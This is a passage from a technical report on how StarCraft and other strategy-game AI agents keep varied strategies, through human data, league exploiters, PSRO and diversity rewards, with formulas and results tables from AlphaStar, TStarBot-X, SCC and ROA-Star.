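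Edit distance does not measure how much a change affects the game. Swapping the first Drone and the Overlord in the human opening would give the same distance of 2 as an early Spawning Pool, but the swap may hardly affect the game, while the early Spawning Pool may lead to a rush.

To compare what was present during the game, the developers used Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ between two lists. If the human had Roaches and Hydralisks and the agent had Roaches and Mutalisks, the distance is two, because the lists differ on Hydralisks and Mutalisks. The lists record only whether something was present, so one Hydralisk counts as much as twenty.

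Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25 per cent, so the agent often played without it. The agent learned a separate prediction for each reward. The quantity that training reduced, called the loss, can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} + \sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{L}_k + w_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - w_H\,H(\pi_\theta)$$

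The first term covers learning from wins and losses, and each 𝓛_k covers learning from one pseudo-reward. H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, and the factors w set how much each part counts.

The pseudo-rewards address the problem that potential-based shaping leaves unsolved. An agent following an air strategy earns some reward for building air units even when it loses, so it keeps practising the strategy. Because z is also an input, the agent can learn to build air units when z includes them, rather than in every game. In its rated games against people, AlphaStar played with z left blank, so it chose its own strategies.

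Wang and colleagues also used z and a KL penalty, but found that their main agent followed a given z only partly. They suspected that it had too little data on each of the hundreds of z values. Depending on which z it received, the agent won between 35 and 65 per cent of games against a version of itself that chose its strategy freely. Some of these human strategies may have been weaker than others, or the agent may have been worse at playing them.

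Wang and colleagues also describe the Reaper rush, in which a Terran player attacks early with fast, mobile infantry. People use it often, but the agents trained to look for weaknesses had great difficulty discovering it and playing it well when they learned from wins and losses alone. Starting these agents from the main agent and rewarding them for following a chosen z made them much stronger at it.

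### How much each use added

Vinyals and colleagues measured these effects by adding one use of human data at a time. The first two rows of the table show an agent that learned without human data and the imitating network without reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitating network | 1,020 |
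| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0, the game's "very easy" opponent 418, and its elite opponent 603. The agent without human data was therefore rated far below the very easy opponent. The other agents learned both the basics of StarCraft and a range of strategies from human games, and the ratings do not separate the effects of the two.

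Reinforcement learning alone added only 84 points to the imitating network. A KL penalty that kept the agent close to human play added another 380. This fits the idea that, without the penalty, the agent loses useful human strategies early in training. The penalty may also have helped by preventing large, erratic changes to the policy. Counting the strategies each agent used would help distinguish these explanations.

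Adding z raised the rating by another 140 points. The researchers tested it only together with the KL penalty, so the table does not show the effect of z alone.

Like AlphaStar's other comparisons, this one used a single map, only Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters. It was also limited to 10 billion steps, or about 2.3 days at AlphaStar's usual training speed, while the final agents trained for 44 days. An agent without human data might have improved a good deal with more time.

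The choice of test opponents also favours agents trained with human data. All 57 opponents came from training that had started with human games, and 17 followed particular human strategies, so an agent that had practised human strategies was better prepared for the test. This advantage cannot explain a rating below the very easy opponent's, but it could make the benefits of the KL penalty and z look larger than they would against less familiar play.

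### Human knowledge on a smaller budget

Han and colleagues used all three of AlphaStar's methods in TStarBot-X but found that the methods did not produce enough variety with much less computing power than AlphaStar had. They therefore added human knowledge in more specific ways.

They took their imitating network and trained six further copies, each on replays that featured one unit or strategy:

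- Hydralisks
- Lurkers
- Mutalisks
- Nydus Networks, which are tunnels for moving an army across the map
- Tunneling Claws, an upgrade that lets Roaches move underground
- worker rushes, in which a player attacks with the units that normally gather resources

In 100 test games each against the elite opponent, the copies built clearly different armies. The copies later served as starting points for exploiters. A copy that already builds Lurkers can spend its training learning to use them well instead of learning how to get them.

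The researchers also tried other common human strategies, but kept these six because they were more competitive. They therefore ruled out some strategies before reinforcement learning started, based on how well a network trained by imitation played them. A good strategy that needs more practice could have failed this test.

Their other addition was a set of hand-written rules for a few critical situations, which they call rule-guided policy search. In these situations, a second KL penalty pulls the agent towards the action that an expert has prescribed. If the expert prescribes a single action a*, the penalty reduces to

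$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$$

The penalty is 4.6 when the agent has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the prescribed action, and 0.69 when it has a 50 per cent chance. The penalty is zero when no rule prescribes an action. The agent can still learn to ignore a rule if doing so wins enough games.

Under the rules, the main agent should get a Lair after seeing that the opponent has one. Against flying units, it should build a Hydralisk den or a Spire, which lets it make flying units of its own. Against Lurkers, it should make Overseers and a Lurker den, and if it sees many Lurkers, it should upgrade to a Hive and make Vipers. In a week-long comparison, the rules made the agent take these actions more often and improved its results slightly.

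Each of these rules responds to something the opponent has done. If no opponent builds Lurkers, the Lurker rules never apply. The rules can therefore help an agent find a counter faster, but an opponent has to introduce the strategy first. In TStarBot-X, exploiters that started from the six specialised networks introduced such strategies.

### When the imitating network is weak

The quality of the network that imitates human play limits how useful a KL penalty towards that play can be. AlphaStar's imitating networks played at the level of Diamond, a league well above the average player. Han and colleagues' network lost about half its games against players in Platinum, one league lower. Han and colleagues suspected this was because their network was smaller and had trained only on Zerg against Zerg games.

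Once an agent has become much better than its reference, the penalty holds back further improvement. The formula compares only probabilities, so it penalises the agent for correcting the reference's mistakes as well as for abandoning its good choices. In the toy model, the same effect keeps the air strategy at 47 per cent.

Han and colleagues' remedy was a new penalty that kept the agent close to a recent version of itself. The league stored a copy of the main agent about every 12 hours, and the penalty measured the agent's divergence from the latest copy, but only during the first four minutes of each game. Because the reference improves along with the agent, it does not hold the agent at the level of the original imitation.

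The researchers used the new penalty for the last 15 of the 57 days of training, and the agent improved faster. A week-long comparison gives better evidence, because they trained leagues with and without the penalty on the same hardware. The league with the penalty did much better against the AlphaStar Surrogate, their rebuilt version of AlphaStar's league.

It is less clear why the method worked. Han and colleagues' objective for this phase still includes the penalty that keeps the agent close to the imitating network, so they added a second restraint without removing the first. The improvement may have come from steadier updates. A run without either restraint would show how much the first had held the agent back.

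A moving reference also protects rare strategies less than a fixed human reference does. Suppose an agent halves its use of a strategy every 12 hours. The penalty for each step is small and shrinks as the strategy becomes rarer. After five days, the agent uses the strategy about a thousandth as often as at the start, and the strategy has nearly disappeared from the reference too. With a fixed human reference, the penalty would have grown as the agent used the strategy less.

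### What human games leave out

Human data makes the strategies it contains easier to find, but does little to help the agent find others. The agent has to discover any strategy missing from the replays by trial and error, and the KL penalty may then discourage its use. In the toy model, suppose that only 1 per cent of human games use the air strategy and that β is 0.2. Even after enough practice to win 75 per cent of its air games, the agent would play air in only 3.6 per cent of games. Someone reading its records could easily conclude that it had tried air units and found them weak.

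People may not use a strategy because it needs more precise control than most players have, or because nobody has thought of it yet. These reasons may not apply to an agent, but an agent trained to stay close to human play could still neglect the strategy without having tested it.

Human replays can help show why an agent doesn't use a strategy. Han and colleagues report that Hydralisks, Lurkers and Mutalisks are common in human games of Zerg against Zerg. Yet AlphaStar's Zerg agent built none of them in the published games of that match-up. A lack of human examples is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the agent more likely stopped building these units during reinforcement learning. If a strategy hardly ever appeared in the replays, the lack of examples would be a plausible cause.

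Wang and colleagues' agent started from human games and trained with both a KL penalty and z, but these methods did not confine it to common human strategies. In June 2020, it played two professional players and beat each of them 2–0. In one match, it used large numbers of landed Vikings, aircraft that can transform and fight on the ground. People seldom did this, and some players later adopted the strategy. This one example does not show how many other strategies the agent missed.

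### Agents that learned without human games

Three recent projects, in games of very different complexity, test whether agents need human games to become strong or can do so through self-play alone.

*Pluto* plays StarCraft: Brood War, the expanded version of the first StarCraft. Its developer describes a single network that controls everything from construction to fighting, plays all three races, and learned by self-play reinforcement learning. The developer mentions no human games in this description and writes that "there is no scripted play".

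*Pluto* picks its opening from a list of named builds. It uses a bandit algorithm, which balances repeating builds that have won with trying others, and keeps a separate record of wins and losses for each opponent. A user can edit these records to steer it towards a particular build.

The developer does not explain where the builds came from. If a person wrote the list, some of the program's variety comes from human knowledge, even if the network never saw a human game. If the builds emerged from training, *Pluto* would be much stronger evidence that self-play can find several openings in a full StarCraft game. The developer has not published a rating, match results or an account of which strategies the program uses, so at present *Pluto* does not show how strong or varied such an agent can be.

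The Warcraft III agent's only published result is against a computer opponent. Warcraft III is another Blizzard strategy game, with smaller armies led by powerful heroes. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that a developer who posts as ToraxXx announced the agent on Reddit in October 2026. According to Voss, the agent won 90 per cent of its games against the game's "insane" opponent, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. All training ran on one desktop computer.

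The agent learned without human data or hand-written strategies. Alongside self-play, it trained against the built-in opponent, whose income the system kept adjusting so that the agent won about half the time. Without such adjustment, an agent might never win and so have nothing to learn from. StarCraft agents use human games to solve the same problem.

A high win rate against a built-in opponent is weak evidence about an agent's range of strategies. TStarBot1 also did well against such opponents, but lost to people who expected its Zergling rush. An opponent that has more money but plays the same way may still be vulnerable to a single plan. Voss does not report any games against people, or which units and openings the Warcraft III agent used.

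The evidence from Generals.io is much stronger. Straka and colleagues trained their agent from a network with random parameters, without the imitation of human games that an earlier agent had relied on. Their agent won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games against people and other programs. It won 70 per cent of its games against humans in the highest rating band, 100 and above.

In some real-time strategy games, agents can therefore reach superhuman play without human games. Instead of copying people, the agent started with the bases close together, and the researchers moved them further apart each time it won at least 60 per cent of its games against random play. This made it easier for the agent to discover how to win without showing it how to play.

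Straka and colleagues also tried pulling the agent towards several simple hand-written policies instead of using an entropy bonus, and saw no improvement. AlphaStar gained 380 points from its pull towards human play, but its reference network was already a fairly strong player, and StarCraft has many more skills that an agent can neglect. In Generals.io, every plan uses the same kind of unit, so a reference policy has less to preserve.

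The amount of training also differs greatly. The Generals.io agent played roughly 55 million games against itself, an estimate based on their average length, in a simulator fast enough to run on a few graphics cards. AlphaStar's agent without human data trained only briefly, in a far more complicated game. No published StarCraft II agent has trained without human data for as long as the final AlphaStar trained, so the rating of 149 shows that human games greatly reduce the training needed, but not that an agent could never do without them.

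Other systems have replaced human games with different kinds of human knowledge. Straka and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human demonstrations but relied on rewards its developers designed by hand and on a pool of past opponents.

Straka and colleagues measured their agent's strength in detail but did not count its openings or plans. One hint about its style is that its games against itself average about 730 turns, compared with 388 in a sample of 10,000 ranked games. But more than a third of the ranked games ended when a player resigned, which the agent cannot do in training, and evenly matched players may also take longer to beat each other. The researchers have released the replays of all 1,147 rated games, so others can check how many different strategies the agent used.

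## Training opponents that look for weaknesses

Human games and an agent's past versions provide only strategies that people or the agent have already used. AlphaStar's training therefore includes exploiters, agents that train to beat the main agent or the league as a whole. The league stores frozen copies of the exploiters as opponents, so the main agent keeps losing to a successful one until it learns a defence.

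An exploiter doesn't need a sound strategy. A risky early attack that most opponents would stop is a good choice if its target cannot stop it.

Straka and colleagues describe systems of this kind as two nested loops. The inner loop trains one policy against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop selects which policies join the pool and sets how often each one plays. In plain self-play the pool holds only the current policy, while a league uses detailed rules to fill it.

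### The rules of AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues trained a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. All of them started from the networks that imitate human play, and some returned to those networks from time to time, losing everything they had learned since.

| | Opponents | When the league stores a copy | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% all stored copies, 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
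| Main exploiter | Main agents, current or past | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every stored copy |
| League exploiter | All stored copies | After beating every copy in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a stored copy, with 25% probability |

AlphaStar's learners processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours and 4 billion took about 22. A league exploiter that always ran to its step limit would reset every 44 hours on average.

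Main exploiters look for flaws in the current main agents. After a reset, a main exploiter would lose almost every game against them, so while its win rate is below 20 per cent, it plays some games against older copies of the main agents, which are easier to beat. League exploiters look for strategies that no member of the league can beat. Main exploiters do not target league exploiters, so a league exploiter's strategy may have serious weaknesses.

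The toy model from the section on trial and error shows why resets help. An agent that starts by playing an air strategy in 10 per cent of games plays it in only 1.3 per cent after 100,000 games. A reset returns the share to 10 per cent, so the agent tries the strategy more often again. But the air strategy needs 124,000 games to overcome its early losses and regain its starting share. An exploiter that reset every 50,000 games would keep restoring variety but never practise the strategy long enough to reach that point.

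### Choosing which opponents to play

The league picks most opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play. If x_B is the agent's win rate against a stored copy B, the probability of playing B is

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents and f is a weighting function. AlphaStar uses two such functions. One is (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that beat the agent. The other is x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, rebuilt the league on a small scale from DeepMind's pseudocode and set p to 2 for main agents. With three candidates, the shares are:

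| Win rate against the opponent | Share with (1 − x)² | Share with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 76% | 21% |

The weights for the first function are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07, so the hardest opponent gets 0.81/1.07, or 76 per cent, of games.

Main agents use this function so that they train often against rare but effective counter-strategies. Suppose a main agent wins 95 per cent of its games against each of 100 old copies but only 20 per cent against one new exploiter. If it played all of them equally often, the exploiter would appear in 1 per cent of games and lower the average win rate by less than a point, so the agent would gain little by learning a defence. With squared weights, the exploiter appears in 72 per cent of games.

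An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero, so it never appears in training games. If the agent later forgot how to beat it, those games would not reveal this. AlphaStar's developers therefore ran extra games outside training to keep the win rates up to date.

Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x), because an agent that loses every game has no wins to learn from. This function can select even matches only if the pool contains evenly matched opponents. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) used it to train agents for Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands. Late in training, the learners in five runs still won 66 to 82 per cent of their games. Most of the pool was older, weaker copies of the learner. The learner also always moved first, and the first player won 63 per cent of games between trained agents, so the run with the lowest win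 rate was close to even.

Prioritised choice also works without exploiters. The MicroRTS system of Leenders and colleagues uses it to pick opponents from a pool of scripted programs, a frozen policy and periodic copies of the learner.

### How much exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues compared three leagues. They rated the main agents on the Elo scale and scored each whole league by relative population performance, which is the expected result when two groups of agents play each other, each using its equilibrium mixture.

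| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points, about twice as much as training with the strategy statistic z did. The whole league also became much harder to exploit.

Some of the gain may have other causes. Of the 57 test opponents, 20 were league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run, so a main agent that had practised against league exploiters was better prepared for the test. Each exploiter also has to be trained, so the larger leagues probably used more computing power. As in AlphaStar's other comparisons, the agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. The ratings do not show whether the main agents used more strategies or became better at defending with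 the same ones.

A 2025 result from the game Generals.io suggests that a varied pool of opponents can help even without exploiters. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* reports that an agent trained against a population of opponents won 70.2 per cent of 2,000 games against the previous version, which had learned by self-play with reward shaping. The researchers added the population last, so the winning agent may also have had more training.

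During AlphaStar's 44 days of training, the main exploiters became less successful against the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. As further evidence, they note that the main agents also improved against 17 separately trained agents that followed particular human strategies.

Two later teams explained the decline in exploiters' win rates differently. Han and colleagues concluded that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with its main agent and that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere. Huang and colleagues, the ROA-Star team, saw a similar decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league and suggested that free exploration becomes less effective as the target gets stronger. Both explanations could be partly right, because an exploiter's win rate falls if the target has fewer weaknesses or if the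 exploiter fails to find those that remain.

### Why the league failed on a smaller budget

Han and colleagues' first attempt to rebuild the league, the AlphaStar Surrogate, settled on early Zerg attacks. At their training speed, giving each exploiter as many steps per period as AlphaStar's exploiters had would have taken more than ten days, so the league would have gained new opponents too slowly. But with shorter periods, exploiters could hardly catch up after a reset, because the main agent never reset and kept improving. The exploiters also started from a weaker imitation-trained network than AlphaStar's, so they had to improve more to catch up.

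In TStarBot-X, the exploiters trained for at most 153 million steps per period, about a 26th of the limit for AlphaStar's main exploiters. Han and colleagues designed three new kinds to make better use of this time:

- **Specific exploiters** start from one of the six networks trained on particular human strategies, such as building Lurkers or Mutalisks. After a reset, they return to that specialised network.
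- **Evolutionary exploiters** continue from whichever earlier exploiter of this kind has the best win rate against the main agent.
- **Adaptive evolutionary exploiters** continue from an earlier exploiter that wins between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent. If several qualify, they choose the one closest to 50 per cent. If none does, they start again from the imitating network.

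In the toy model, a specialised start can help a lot. If the agent begins by playing air in half its games, the air strategy regains its starting share after 8,900 games instead of 124,000.

Evolutionary exploiters get stronger, but they tend to refine one strategy. In trials, Han and colleagues found that short training periods filled the league with strong, similar exploiters. The sudden change in opponents disrupted the main agent's predictions of how its games would end.

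The adaptive rule, which Han and colleagues illustrate with an example, avoids this by leaving a successful exploiter alone until the main agent has begun to counter it. The rule considers only models that no later model has continued.

| Period | Win rates of earlier models against the main agent | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Model 1: between 20% and 50% | Model 1 |
| 3 | Model 2: above 50% | Imitating network |
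| 4 | Model 2: 48%, model 3: 40% | Model 2 |

By period 4, the main agent had practised against model 2 and reduced that model's win rate to below half, so the exploiter could return to model 2's strategy and improve it.

The full 57-day run used eight exploiters, all with the adaptive rule. Six started from the specialised networks and two from the general one. The exploiters stayed competitive throughout, and on the last day the main agent won more than half its games against nearly every stored model except a few recent exploiters.

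### Varied opponents and strong opponents

Han and colleagues tested the new exploiters by training leagues for a week each on the same total hardware. The Surrogate had four exploiters with 16 graphics cards each, while the new league had eight with 8 cards each. Against the Surrogate, the new league's relative population performance rose only slightly, but the main agent improved clearly.

Han and colleagues give two reasons for the small rise. Early in training, the adaptive exploiters quickly overtook the weak main agent, so the rule reset them to their starting networks, much like ordinary exploiters. Each one also had half the computing power of a Surrogate exploiter.

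The new exploiters used a much wider range of units, buildings and upgrades on the last day of the week. Varied opponents therefore seem to have helped the main agent, even though the league as a whole was hardly stronger. The number of exploiters, their starting networks and the reset rule all changed at once, so the comparison does not show which mattered most.

Much of the variety came from the human games used to train the specialised networks, so the experiment is stronger evidence that exploiters can preserve several known strategies during reinforcement learning than that they can discover new ones.

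### Starting exploiters from the main agent

Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with SCC, their Terran agent. As the league grew stronger, an exploiter that started from the imitating network took longer and longer to become useful. They solved this with agent branching, in which they copy the current main agent and train the copy with rewards for winning and for following a chosen human strategy z. They can choose the z that already wins most often against the main agent, to find a weakness quickly, or a strategy they want the main agent to face.

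After practising against Reaper rushes produced in this way, the main agent could cope with them even when people used them.

A branched exploiter starts with all of the main agent's skill, but also with its habits. If the main agent has forgotten how to use air units, so has the copy. The reward for following z has to be strong enough to overcome these inherited habits.

Wang and colleagues also trained three main agents. The first trained for about 58 days. The second joined about 15 days later, starting from the same imitating network, and caught up within another 15 days. The third branched off the first and trained for about 15 days. Even the two that started from the same network came to play differently, which gave the league more variety.

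SCC won 17 of 20 test games against four players, ranked from Diamond to Grandmaster, at different stages of its training. Wang and colleagues asked the players to try risky surprise attacks in some games. They report that SCC responded well, but do not give separate results for those games. Each agent had about 30 years of game experience, compared with 200 for AlphaStar. The researchers did not train a league without branching or with only one main agent, so the match results do not show how much either change contributed.

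### Giving exploiters a direction

ROA-Star uses both kinds of starting point. Huang and colleagues trained it only for Protoss against Protoss, on one map, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. They grouped similar build orders from 120,938 human games and drew equally from each group to get 193 strategies.

During training, the system tracks the main agent's win rate when told to follow each strategy on this list. It also tracks the execution deviation, which is the edit distance between the build order the agent was told to follow and the one it carried out. The deviation is important because a strategy can have a low win rate just because the agent does not know how to play it.

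At each reset, an exploiter takes one of three forms:

| Form | Chance | Starting network | Strategy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | Current main agent | One with a win rate in the top 10% |
| Explorative | 50% | Imitating network | One with an execution deviation in the top 15% |
| Unconditioned | 20% | Imitating network | None |

The exploiter keeps the same strategy until its next reset. An exploitative exploiter spends this time refining a plan that already works, mainly by improving its unit control. An explorative exploiter practises one of the roughly 29 plans that the main agent follows least accurately, so it targets strategies that the main agent may never have learned to play.

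AlphaStar's pseudo-reward did a poor job of guiding agents toward unusual strategies. One strategy on the list has 20 items, including a Dark Shrine and two Dark Templar, the invisible fighters that the building unlocks. An agent that builds everything except those three items has an edit distance of only 3, even though the strategy depends on them. Huang and colleagues saw agents collect reward by building common units and skipping the critical ones.

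They therefore rewarded explorative exploiters only for the correct items before the first mistake. In the example, an agent that skips the Dark Shrine, which is the eleventh item, earns nothing for any item after the tenth. An additional loss term, −log π(a_m | s, z), raises the probability of the action a_m that builds the missing item. This term has the same form as TStarBot-X's penalty for ignoring an expert's rule, but here the next action comes from the human build order.

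Huang and colleagues tested this on six rarely executed strategies. They measured how often the agent built the last item correctly after getting all the earlier ones right. After 400 million steps, the rate was zero for all six with AlphaStar's reward, and between 50 and 80 per cent with the new method. The agent completes a whole build order less often, because it has to get every item right. If it had a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 20 items right, it would complete the list in 12 per cent of games.

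### Learning what the opponent is doing

A main agent that knows many counter-strategies also has to recognize when to use each one. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network on human games to infer what the fog of war hides: how many of each unit and building the opponent has, what research is under way, and where important buildings stand. During league training, they kept this network fixed and gave its summary of the opponent's strategy to the agent.

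They also rewarded scouting. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns

$$r_t = \max\big(H(t) - H(t_{\min}),\,0\big)$$

where H is the error of the network's predictions and t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the error is lowest. If scouting reduces the error from 2.0 to 1.4, the agent earns 0.6. It loses nothing when the error grows, because prediction naturally gets harder as a game goes on.

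This reward does not meet the condition for safe shaping. If the error rises back to 2.0 and falls to 1.4 again, the agent earns another 0.6, so in principle it could gain reward by letting its information go out of date. Huang and colleagues do not report that this happened. In 2,000 games against an agent without these additions, the agent with them discovered new enemy buildings much sooner.

They then tested both agents against four opponents trained to follow fixed strategies.

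| Opponent | Win rate without opponent modelling | Win rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Void Rays, a flying unit | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templar from a hidden building | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers that can teleport | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors, which fire explosive shots | 48% | 58% |

The gains of 6 points could be due to chance if each result is based on about 100 games, as in the paper's tournaments. The gain against Stalkers is much too large to be due to chance. Both agents still preferred the same sequence of advanced buildings, but the one with opponent modelling changed its first choice more readily to suit the opponent, so the improvement came more from better responses than from a new default plan.

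### ROA-Star against an AlphaStar-style league

For their comparisons, Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and gave it the same hardware as ROA-Star. They trained several versions for five days and recorded each main agent's lowest win rate against any other main agent.

| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar-style | 6% |
| With exploiters that follow random human strategies | 12% |
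| With opponent modelling | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star (both additions) | 50% |

The labels in the paper's chart are ambiguous, but only this order fits the text. It suggests that giving exploiters any human strategy helps, that choosing the strategy by the main agent's record helps more, and that opponent modelling improves both considerably.

A ten-day comparison included every model from both leagues as a test opponent.

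| | AlphaStar-style | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The AlphaStar-style agent won 70 per cent of its games on average but almost never beat one particular opponent. As in AlphaStar's comparison of training opponents, the average does not show the weakness.

These results come from a rebuilt league that trained much less than DeepMind's, so they do not show that ROA-Star would beat the original AlphaStar. Each ROA-Star agent used 64 graphics cards and played 2,400 games at once, while each AlphaStar agent played 16,000. Over 50 days, ROA-Star's main agent learned from 44 billion steps, just under a quarter of AlphaStar's total.

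ROA-Star's exploiters were also more varied. For example, they used proxy strategies, in which a player hides important buildings near the enemy base. Some of this variety comes directly from assigning them different plans.

In the rebuilt AlphaStar league, exploiters lost their effectiveness over the ten days, while ROA-Star's main agent always had evenly matched opponents. This supports the view that exploiters can decline because they search badly, not only because the target has become robust. The evidence is not conclusive because an exploitative exploiter starts as a copy of the main agent, so it is evenly matched before it has found any weakness.

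### Professional players as exploiters

Huang and colleagues also had people look for weaknesses. The three professionals who faced the final ROA-Star agent played 20 games each, in two sessions a week apart. They could study replays during breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to try different strategies.

The agent beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It led early on, but its overall win rate fell as the players learned more about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could beat it consistently.

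The totals don't fully show how the later games went. ROA-Star won a best-of-five series against every player. If those series were the first five games, it won at least three of them, and so at most 7 of the remaining 15 against Jieshi and at most 7 of 15 against MacSed. Those results are close enough to even to be chance, but they would also be expected if the players had begun to find weaknesses. More games would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

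The agent also played two best-of-three matches against herO, who was then the world's second-ranked Protoss professional. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 1–2.

### The risk of a shared blind spot

The main objection to league training is that an exploiter can find only the strategies that its own exploration reaches. AlphaStar's exploiters learned by the same method as its main agents, started from the same human games and received a similar penalty for departing from human play. A strategy that this method almost never finds would be missing from the whole league, so no main agent would learn to stop it.

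In the three-strategy game, for example, a league that never found defence would show no weakness in a main agent that always rushes.

Adding more exploiters of the same kind helps very little. In the earlier calculation, a plan needs ten decisions, each with a 5 per cent chance. Using twelve learners instead of one makes the full plan 12 times as likely to appear, but raising the chance of each decision from 5 to 6.4 per cent would do the same. Using a network that has already practised the plan helps far more, which is why the specialised starts in TStarBot-X and the assigned strategies in SCC and ROA-Star are promising.

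Those methods can introduce only strategies that people already know, and a league does not reliably cover even those. Human players beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes, even though its developers had included a cannon rush among their test strategies.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies from several training methods in a two-player task outside StarCraft. It froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. League training had made its policy more robust, but the new exploiter still succeeded in 94 per cent of games against it. A frozen policy is easier to beat than one that keeps learning, and the exploiter may have won through better execution rather than a new strategy. Even so, league training had left the policy with a large weakness that an opponent trained against it could exploit.

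Opponents from outside the league may cover some of these gaps. Ananda Kumar changed one setting in the card-game league so that at least 40 per cent of opponent choices came from a fixed set, which included a random player, a rule-based program and agents trained by other methods. The resulting agents were the hardest to beat for all four outside opponents tested. The random player and the rule-based program were two of those four, and the other two were language models that had not been used in training. Against other league-trained agents, the same agents did badly, with an average rank of 17.7 out of 20. A developer who chose the final agent by its rating within the league would therefore have rejected the agents that did best against outside opponents.

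## Rewarding agents for being different from one another

An exploiter keeps a new strategy only if the strategy wins, so it tends to drop promising strategies that need practice. Some researchers therefore reward agents for differing from one another, which gives an agent a reason to continue with an unusual strategy that is still losing.

Agents seldom play differently from one another without such a reward. In *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, *PopGen* found that self-play agents with different random starting points mostly put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or scooped up the soup. Adding saved versions of the same agents did not help, because those versions differed only in skill.

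It is hard to define what should count as different. Two StarCraft agents can move their Roaches along different paths and still carry out the same attack, so they differ in behaviour but not in strategy. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that reinforcement learning has no consistent definition of diversity. Some measures compare what agents do, and others compare which opponents they beat.

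### Adding one best response at a time

Many of these methods build on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO builds up a group of agents by repeating four steps:

1. Play the agents against one another and record the results in a payoff matrix.
2. Compute an equilibrium mixture of the agents.
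3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the group.

In the game of rush, economy and defence from the first section, the loop runs as follows:

| Agents in the group | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | Rush | Defence, which wins 70% |
| Rush, defence | Defence | Economy, which wins 70% |
| Rush, defence, economy | 25% rush, 50% defence, 25% economy | Nothing wins more than 50% |

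PSRO finds the exact equilibrium with three agents, whereas the mixture from fictitious self-play can still be exploited for 0.6 points after 1,000 versions. If its best responses are exact, PSRO always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. But it may have to add every strategy in the game first, as it does here, and StarCraft has far too many strategies to add them all.

Lanctot and colleagues also point out that a best response to an equilibrium gets no practice against strategies that the equilibrium leaves out. In the second row of the table, the new economic agent trains only against defence, although it would lose 90 per cent of its games to a rush. To remedy this, they give every agent in the group a minimum chance of being picked as an opponent.

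PSRO does not reward strategies for being different from one another. It adds a new strategy only when the learner finds one that beats the current mixture, so if the learner explores badly, PSRO can miss winning strategies, just as a league can.

### Rewarding a new pattern of results

Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, compare agents by their rows in the payoff matrix M. Agents that beat and lose to the same opponents count as similar. The diversity of a group is

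$$\text{Diversity} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(I - (MM^\top + I)^{-1}\big)$$

where I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. The formula gives the average size of a random sample from the group, drawn in a way that makes similar agents unlikely to appear together. The probability of drawing a particular set of agents is proportional to a determinant, which is zero if two of them have identical rows.

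Suppose a group contains one agent, which always beats an opponent that rushes and wins as often as it loses against one that plays for economy. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The table shows how adding a second agent affects the group's diversity.

| Second agent | Result against rush | Result against economy | Diversity of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 |
| A copy of the first | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
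| One that also beats economy | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| One that always loses to economy | 1 | −1 | 1.00 |

The new agent trains on its average result plus a bonus, which is τ times the group's diversity. The last two agents in the table get the same bonus, although one has learned to beat the economic opponent and the other could be losing on purpose. If both opponents are equally common, the copy averages 0.5 and the deliberate loser averages 0, but the deliberate loser gets a higher total when τ is above 1.5.

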